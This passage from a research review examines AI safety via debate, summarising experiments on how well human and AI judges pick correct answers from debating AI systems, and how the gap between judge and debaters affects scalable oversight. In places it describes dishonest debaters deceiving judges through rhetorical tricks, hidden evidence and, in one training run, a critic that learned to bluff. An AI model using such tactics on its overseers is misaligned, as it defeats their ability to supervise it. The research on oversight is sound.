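2. **Can we tell good judges from bad ones?** Experimenters could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had longer to think.
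3. **Does the ability carry over from one subject to another?** Knowledge often doesn't, but skill at evaluating arguments might.
4. **Can people learn to judge better?** Options include practice, formal training in mapping out arguments, and review by other judges.
5. **Which questions do people answer well?** Some biases may shrink if a question asks about "10 people in 1,000" instead of "a probability of 1%".
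6. **Do some kinds of debate make judging easier?** Calm, factual statements may help.
7. **Do groups judge better than individuals?** They could vote, discuss the debate or review one another's reasoning.

Irving and colleagues cite psychological research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. In another study they cite, people who were good at thinking of alternative versions of an argument's premises were less prone to it. The evidence on time pressure was mixed. One experiment found that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, so calm debates aren't necessarily easier to judge.

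The third question matters most. Experimenters can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, but developers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Unless good judgement carries over from the first kind of question to the second, a judge's record in experiments does little to predict how accurately they will judge the second kind.

### Finding and training superjudges

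Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates. They got the idea from superforecasters, a small group of people who are unusually good at predicting world events.

US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project put the top 2% each year into teams for the next. If these forecasters had just been lucky, their results should have fallen towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this didn't happen in either of the two years studied, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

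*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases also helped ordinary forecasters, making their forecasts 6–11% more accurate than a control group's. The study measured accuracy with Brier scores, which are based on the squared difference between each forecast and what happened.

This precedent is encouraging because it suggests that both selection and training can work. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The precedent doesn't show how much selection and training each contributed to their success, since the best forecasters also got motivated teammates.

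Superjudges are harder to trust than forecasters because debaters adapt to their judge, while world events don't adapt to the people predicting them. Suppose a superjudge is right 95% of the time against ordinary debaters and errs mainly when an argument uses elaborate statistics. Training would teach the debaters to use elaborate statistics. Experimenters would therefore have to test a superjudge against debaters who have practised against that judge, or very similar ones, to find out whether the superjudge is better.

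There may also not be enough good judges. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that training an advanced AI system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. If only 2% of people were good enough, finding 10,000 judges would mean testing half a million. Training judges would help, and so would an AI model that imitates their verdicts, although the model might not share their skill. Askell planned to test people on questions with known answers before AI training begins, then use only those who did well. The test could introduce its own bias, for example by mostly selecting people with similar educations and opinions.

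### Asking the judge after every statement

Experimenters can also check whether a debate has gone on long enough by asking for the judge's opinion along the way and seeing whether it settles, as Irving and colleagues suggest.

Suppose two judges, in separate debates, say how likely they think it is that Alice's answer is right.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
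| First judge | 50% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 42% | 74% | 43% |
| Second judge | 50% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 57% | 60% | 59% |

The first judge agrees with whoever spoke last. Bob wins after six statements, but Alice would probably have won after seven, so we learn almost nothing from the verdict. The second judge began the same way but has nearly stopped changing their mind. If someone had recorded only the final verdicts, the two debates would have looked equally conclusive.

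This convergence test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can answer independently. But it can't show that a judge's settled opinion is correct, since a judge who shares the dishonest debater's prejudice may quickly settle on the wrong answer.

Asking judges for their opinions during a debate can also affect it. Judges who have just said they are 80% sure may be reluctant to change their minds, which would make the debate look more settled than it is. In Michael and colleagues' study, the debaters could see the new probabilities the judge gave each round. This helps an honest debater notice a misunderstanding, but it also shows a dishonest one which tactics are working. Experimenters could avoid both effects by having separate groups of judges read transcripts that stop at different points, and asking each group only once. For a debate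 with six statements, this would take seven groups of judges instead of one.

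## What happened when people judged debates?

OpenAI's physics debates revealed tactics that could defeat a judge, but the team didn't measure how often judges were right. Researchers at New York University began to measure this in 2022, using questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most of its passages are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The stories are obscure, so few judges will already know what happens in them, and the experimenters can check judges' decisions against an answer key.

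### Two studies that found no benefit

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right.

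These judges could search the story itself during the 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the extracts and the arguments as well. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It was 72–74% with the extracts and 68–72% with both the extracts and the arguments.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so nobody had rebutted the false ones. In a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers write rebuttals. They also kept only the better half of 32 judges and allowed them five minutes per judgement. After reading the rebuttals, judges were right 72% of the time, wrong 21% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the extracts, they were right 75% of the time and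 wrong 18% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the arguments helped.

The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain if they were less than 75% sure, rather than less than 60%. Wrong answers fell to about 13%, with or without arguments, but judges also gave fewer right answers.

### Judges who never saw the story

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by hiding the story from the judge. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of the university's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions, had no time limit, and decided when to stop.

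Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also more efficient, averaging 2.7 rounds and revealing 3.5% of the story, compared with 4 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled because debates began in February but consultancies didn't begin until June, when some of the participants had changed.

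When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing as a dishonest consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so a debate opponent had much more to correct.

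Accuracy alone doesn't show how confident judges were when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues ranked judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1, while one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so by this measure the average debate was only slightly better than no session at all, and the average consultancy was worse than none.

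### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

A few months later, AI debaters did much better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo for the debaters, again with QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

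The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The main test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a test on 24 other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also had people judge weaker debaters, built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, and accuracy was lower. So between 2023 and 2024, better AI debaters seem to have made judges more accurate. All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so we can infer little from the results about how well people would cope with the lies a current model could construct.

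### Judges who already had an opinion

Few judges in the story experiments began with an opinion about which answer was right. In 91% of the debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This made belief bias hard to test.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 instead, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Judges gave an answer before and after each session, which took about 11 minutes.

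| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both improved by about seven points after debates. The study reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points), mainly because consultants misled the mainstream judges more. But this difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13 in an analysis that allowed for repeated judgements by the same people).

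Debate helped mostly by misleading people less often than consultancy did. Among judges who began confident and right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Among those who began confident and wrong, 33% corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that an opponent makes firmly held mistakes easier to correct.

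Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2026, with 507 people and much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges began with the right general view of their topic and half with the wrong one. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than an existing market. Each person read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

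Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group's gain overstates the effect of debate, because that group started well below chance. Judges who ignored their first answer and guessed at random would have improved from 41% to 50% on average. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. That is too few to tell whether the nine-point difference in final accuracy is real, and 92 judges guessing at random would match or beat the debate group's final accuracy about 9% of the time.

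Better evidence that the judges beat chance comes from another part of the experiment, where people read a debate before discussing it in a group. Their verdicts before the discussion, combined with those of the first set of judges, were 61% accurate. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%.

Combining judges' votes looked more useful than having them talk. When Carro and colleagues did this, group accuracy after debate was 62.5%, or 65.3% if more confident judges had more weight. Khan and colleagues also raised accuracy on the story questions, from 88% to at least 95%, by combining six judges' verdicts. They couldn't tell whether the extra judges corrected one another's mistakes or a better debate on the same question made up for a poor one.

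### Can rhetoric change the verdict?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested dishonest persuasion more directly. In four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused a tempting but innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches, keeping the accusations and underlying facts the same, to use one of four tricks: fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information, including fallacies, using impressive jargon, or making the speeches longer.

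Each of 369 people read one debate without seeing the story. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they named the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Each of the four tricks seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one of them.

Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to pick that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). This suggests that warning judges might help, though people who notice tricks may simply be more careful readers.

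The experiment didn't give the opponent a chance to expose the trick. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent was still replying to the original version. In a real debate, the opponent could tell the judge that a paragraph is jargon and adds nothing. The study also never let both sides use tricks, although training would probably teach both to do so. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges without pushing any the other way, so typical rhetoric might have less effect.

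Liu and colleagues also report that judges did better when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But the truthful side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference may have nothing to do with speaking order. The stories in which it spoke first may just have been easier.

### How a weak comparison can flatter debate

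The benefit of debate depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

| Study | Accuracy with debate | With one adviser | With no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 72% | Not tested | 75% (story and extracts) |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 70% | 60% | 63% (before the debate) |
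| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | 41% (before the debate) |

Khan and colleagues' result could be described as a gain of 28 points over guessing or 10 points over consultancy. Neither figure measures how well people would judge with an ordinary AI adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the main experiments in which debate beat consultancy used consultants who were wrong half the time.

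We can use the COVID-19 study to estimate how much judges' accuracy depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. If the consultant is right with probability r, judges' accuracy is therefore 84% × r + 37% × (1 − r). In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right roughly 88% of the time with an honest human consultant and 60% of the time with a dishonest one.

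| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy, COVID-19 claims | Accuracy, hidden stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 74% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 85% |
| Debate, for comparison | 70% | 84% |

So a lone adviser that was right 70% of the time would have matched debate on the COVID-19 claims, and one that was right about 86% of the time would have matched it on the stories. This assumes that judges trust the adviser as much as before. If they knew it was usually right, they would probably trust it more and do even better on average.

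In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also saw the model's best argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have got that score by accepting its answers.

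But a person who accepts every answer from a model that is 75% accurate isn't supervising it, because neither they nor the developer learns which answers are wrong. In the COVID-19 study, a consultant who was right 90% of the time would still mislead judges in most of the cases where the consultant was wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, which didn't use debate, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

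A fair test of debate would therefore report accuracy separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. It would also help to compare debate with the stronger baseline that Arnesen and colleagues used, in which two consultants argue for different answers without replying to each other. Debate still beat this baseline with an AI judge, but none of the human studies made the comparison. The nearest equivalent to the baseline in those studies is Parrish and colleagues' first study, in which the two writers worked independently.

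### Why debate helped in some studies but not others

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differed from Parrish and colleagues'. Debates in the Michael study could always go on for another round, which discouraged debaters from telling lies that their opponent might expose. The judges could also ask questions, and they had to depend on the debaters because they couldn't look at the story.

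Khan and colleagues' results make the first two reasons less convincing. Their judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read a finished transcript. Debate also helped even though every debate stopped after three rounds. This suggests that hiding the story accounted for most of the difference in results, although the later studies also had better-trained judges and more skilful debaters.

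Letting the judge ask questions may still matter in other subjects. In a debate about a story, the judge understands what is being debated and mainly needs the right quotation. The lay judge in the debate about PP and BPP misunderstood what was being debated, so more quotations wouldn't have helped.

Judges can get debates wrong by stopping too soon. In a quarter of the human debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judges had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds. The scoring rule may have encouraged early stopping by penalizing judges for each extra round. Requiring one more round after a change of mind would be an easy fix.

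Verified quotations probably explain much of the benefit. Of 16 judges who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, extracts from the story improved accuracy and arguments didn't. These findings fit together well, though the studies used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues gave their comparison group the extracts too, so they measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues compared debate with having no quotations, so the 28-point gain they found includes the benefit of the quotations.

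In both of Parrish and colleagues' studies, judges who saw the extracts for both answers without the arguments did slightly better than those who also saw the arguments, though all of them could search the story. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges who couldn't see the story were also more accurate without the arguments than with the full debate, because the arguments gave the dishonest debater more opportunity to mislead them. If the same were true of people who couldn't see the story, the debaters would help them mainly by finding extracts to support each answer.

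The opponent still matters on this view. Human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. A dishonest consultant can quote passages that support the wrong answer and leave out the one that refutes it. In a debate, an honest opponent has a strong incentive to find that passage.

### How the judges went wrong

Michael et al. and Khan et al. read the sessions in which judges picked the wrong answer and recorded what went wrong. A wrong answer could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

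| Cause of a wrong verdict | Debates, Michael | Consultancies, Michael | Debates, Khan | Consultancies, Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side didn't answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge missed a clear argument or evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

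The main problem in consultancies was concealment. When judges asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, dishonest consultants didn't provide it, and the judges couldn't tell whether any existed.

The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater failed to find or use the decisive passage. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters often repeated a quotation they had already used when the story contained a better one. Successful manipulation was less common. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges got only about 24 human debates wrong. The dishonest debater exploited a false intuition in about seven of these (29%) and won through style or emotion in about two (8%). Honest debaters sometimes lost because they said something false, and at least one did so deliberately, thinking it would help.

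Both teams conclude that more capable debaters should make judges more accurate, since a stronger honest debater would make fewer mistakes. That doesn't follow from the error counts, because a stronger model would also argue the dishonest side better, and neither team counted the better lies that dishonest debaters could have told. The honest debater's mistakes are easier to find. A researcher who knows the answer can reread the story and find the quotation the honest debater should have used. To find the dishonest debater's mistakes, the researcher would have to look at debates the honest side won and invent a better lie, a difficulty that Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

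Researchers also can't easily separate one debater's failure to quote key evidence from the other's persuasive lie. Suppose Bob falsely says that the captain left the ship to save his crew, and the judge believes him because Alice overlooked the sentence in which the captain admits he was running away. A researcher could correctly record this as Alice's mistake or as Bob's successful deception.

Judges' high confidence was only a partly reliable sign that they were right. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge comments, verdicts with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. But Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure after a human debate. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

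### From a hidden story to a harder task

The story experiments are good evidence that people can use debate to judge something they haven't read. Debate could also help people judge long contracts, company records or an AI agent's activity logs, where debaters can likewise quote passages that software can check. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

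Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but each debate concerned a 5,000-word story, short enough for the honest debater to read twice. Their result gives little reassurance about debates over a codebase or scientific literature that neither debater has time to check in full.

The answers also tend to rest on a few sentences. Even so, Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess. They don't say how common such questions were among the debates that judges got right, so we can't calculate how much harder they were to judge. Still, we would expect this kind of failure when a conclusion depends on a pattern across hundreds of examples, or on an expert's experience, instead of a sentence the debater can quote.

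The story experiments also weren't designed to test a capability gap. Carro and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because the AI debaters knew much more than the judges. But judges who know less can still understand the evidence, just as a person who has never heard of a supersonic airliner can understand a paragraph about one. None of these studies tested what happens when a judge reads all the relevant evidence and still doesn't understand it.

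## Does debate stop helping as the debaters outgrow the judge?

None of the human studies deliberately varied the capability gap between debaters and judge. Researchers can't easily recruit people who are slightly worse at judging in every respect, but they can swap in a weaker AI judge and rerun the test. Most of the evidence on wider gaps therefore comes from AI judges.

The gap between debaters and judge can widen because the judge gets weaker or because the debaters get better. The weakest judges have often gained nothing from debate, while better debaters have usually made judges slightly more accurate. The second case is more relevant, because AI systems will improve while people stay about as capable as they are now. But researchers have tested it over only a small range of debater ability.

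### Weaker judges, same debaters

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and had four models judge them: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, the weakest. All four are now obsolete, but the design is still useful because it varied the judge while keeping the debaters the same.

They used nine sets of questions, each offering a right and a wrong answer:

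- Three sets were about a passage that only the debaters could read.
- Five sets covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge.
- One set combined text with images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. On questions about a passage hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering alone without the passage. All the judges did best when they could read the passage.

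On the five sets with only a capability gap, the effect of debate depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro are not very informative because it was as capable as the debaters. The results for the two judges in between are the most informative, and those judges gained little or nothing from debate.

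Gemma 7B may have failed because it was too far behind these particular debaters, or because it lacked the skill to follow any debate. If the gap is the problem, human judges will eventually fall too far behind as debaters improve. If judges only need a certain level of skill, as Irving and Askell conjectured, people who are skilled enough now will still be skilled enough when the debaters improve. We can't tell which explanation is right from an experiment that changes only the judge.

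### Better debaters, same judge

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters while keeping Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The debaters were the same four models, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that wrote four arguments and submitted the most persuasive. Each debater made one opening argument.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate on questions about a hidden passage, but hardly changed its accuracy on the other questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge relied more on the debaters when it couldn't see the passage. This fits the human studies, in which a good debater helped mainly by finding the right quotation.

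These results are encouraging, but they give little evidence about a large gap in ability, because no debater in them was a stronger model than the judge. Results were roughly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, but it is only modestly weaker. Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit from persuasive debaters, but only on QuALITY stories.

### Three measures that can move in different directions

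Whether debate "helps" depends on what researchers measure. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- **Judge accuracy** is the share of verdicts that are correct.
- **Debate's gain** is judge accuracy with debate minus accuracy under some other arrangement, such as the judge working alone.
- **The honest side's advantage** is how much better a debater does by defending a right answer than by defending a wrong one.

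If experimenters assign two equally skilled debaters to opposite answers, the honest debater wins exactly when the judge is right, so judge accuracy also measures the honest side's advantage. But in most of the recent training studies, Alice proposes her own answer, Bob criticises it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Judge accuracy then also depends on how often Alice is right.

The following invented numbers show what could happen as Alice improves.

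| | Weaker Alice | Stronger Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers the judge accepts, without a critic | 75% | 95% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts, without a critic | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers the judge accepts, with debate | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts, with debate | 30% | 60% |
| **Judge accuracy with debate** | 76% | 85% |
| **Debate's gain over no critic** | +11 points | −2.5 points |
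| **Honest side's advantage with debate** | 50 points | 30 points |

Judge accuracy rises from 76% to 85% because Alice gives fewer wrong answers, even though the judge now accepts twice as large a share of them. But debate's gain becomes negative, because without a critic the judge could be right 87.5% of the time by accepting nearly all of Alice's answers.

Removing the critic would still be a mistake. Without one, the stronger Alice would be only 15 percentage points more likely to win with a right answer than with a wrong one. Alice learns from this difference in training, and debate doubles it.

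Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues considered only cases where an AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions about a passage the judges couldn't see, it chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate when this system argued alone, as a consultant, than when it debated an opponent. But they found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, they caught far more of its wrong answers, though they also rejected some right ones.

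The honest side can also have a large advantage when debate barely helps the judge, if at all. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, this advantage was especially large on questions without a hidden passage, where judges did little or no better with debate than alone. One likely reason is that a judge who already knows the answer will side with whoever defends it.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore proposes measuring the honest side's advantage directly by comparing an AI system's reward for arguing for the true answer with its reward for arguing for the false one. Researchers can also use this measure to compare debate with other forms of supervision that give the judge different amounts of information.

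### When can a weak judge make use of a critic?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which a critic helps. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend the solution without a critic. This baseline is fairer than ordinary consultancy because no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

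The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so there was no information gap. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much debate improved the judge's score.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
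| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Of the five results, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

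The score is called macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues chose it because a judge can get a respectable accuracy without assessing the solutions. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. This judge's score for right solutions is 0.75, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that are right (60%) and the share of right solutions that the judge accepts (100%). The score for wrong solutions is zero because the judge never rejects any, so macro-F1 is about 0.38.

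Macro-F1 can be biased towards a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if they are random. When a reader raised this, the researchers calculated that this bias could explain only about one of the 14 points gained by the larger Qwen pair. Plain accuracy also rose, by about 8 points for that pair and 11 for each of the logic pairs.

Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed.

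### What the judge needs to be able to do

The size of the capability gap didn't predict where debate would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five times as many puzzles as its judge, and the judge still gained 14 points. Qwen3-4B, a judge much closer in capability to its debaters, gained nothing. The puzzles were harder than the programming problems, so these solving rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a judge can benefit from a critic on problems it usually can't solve.

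Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that did separate the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which it wasn't in the two unsuccessful pairs. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says.

To test the second condition, the researchers measured how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself when it reached the correct verdict. In the successful pairs, it did so at least 91% of the time after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time after hearing only the proposer, but just 31% of the time after a debate, when it began to summarise the two sides instead of checking them.

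The researchers conclude that debate helps only if the judge has a minimum level of ability, which varies between subjects. When they later tested three pairs on competition mathematics, the larger Qwen pair improved again, and so did the gpt-oss pair, which had failed on code. The pair with Qwen3-4B as judge showed no clear improvement on either code or mathematics.

The mathematics results also show that debate's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 after a debate, 0.68 after hearing the proposer defend the solution, and 0.75 after reading the solution with no further argument. Debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but did not improve on the solution alone. In the three successful pairs on code and logic, by contrast, debate beat the bare solution by at least 15 points.

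The floor is plausible but not established, since it rests on only eight comparisons. It also comes from debates in which the critic had no reason to lie. Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic more than their checking suggests, because their scores were within three points of the critic's own. Deferring works well when the critic is honest and usually right. But in Google DeepMind's training experiment, the critic learned to bluff, and a weakened judge often believed it. So a judge probably needs more ability to resist a dishonest critic than to benefit from an honest one.

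This may also explain why the two groups disagree about replies. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave the judge the full benefit, and that letting both sides continue changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. But in their 2026 training runs, where Bob was bluffing, replies helped the weakened judge.

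If a judge is too weak to choose between opposing arguments, another format might work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. This did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge tested, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of advisers. The format also lacks debate's zero-sum incentive to expose an opponent's lies.

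### How should researchers measure the gap?

The gap between a judge and the debaters is hard to measure because no single number describes a model's ability. Carro and colleagues used general benchmark rankings, which put their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, above all their AI judges. They argue that these rankings capture a broad range of abilities, including persuasion, but acknowledge that they are a limited measure.

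GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered about 85% of the questions correctly before reading a debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time (p = 0.068). Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, but the judges' initial accuracy didn't predict which of them would benefit.

The judge and debaters may also differ in kind. Elasky and colleagues' pairs all came from a single developer, so the critic and judge may have shared blind spots. Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn that their models had similar designs and training, and that a gap between people and much more capable AI systems could lead to different kinds of failure.

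### Predicting the effect of a larger gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a general relationship between the gap and the chance of successful supervision. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into an expected score. A player who is D points behind has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

If D is 0, this is 50%. If D is 400, it is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

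Engels and colleagues had more than a dozen models judge one another's debates and rated each model as a judge and as a debater. They compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot replies they prefer.

Engels and colleagues expected the relationship between a model's general ability and its game rating to have three parts. Below some level of ability, the model can't play the game at all and its rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as anyone can, and then it stays flat again. They kept only the parts of this curve that their data supported.

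In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability on three of four sets of questions, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. On the fourth set, neither changed much. The researchers expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because a more capable debater also faces a more capable opponent.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well people could supervise a much stronger model through a chain of judges. A trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next judge, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 72% chance each would both succeed only 52% of the time. With the best number of steps, they put debate's chance of success at 51.7% when the final model is 400 points above the first judge in general ability.

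This is much higher than 9% because 400 points of general ability are not the same as 400 points in the debate game. But it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The basic Elo formula doesn't account for this, so its expected score falls towards zero as D increases. A judge could score 9% only by being misled almost every time.

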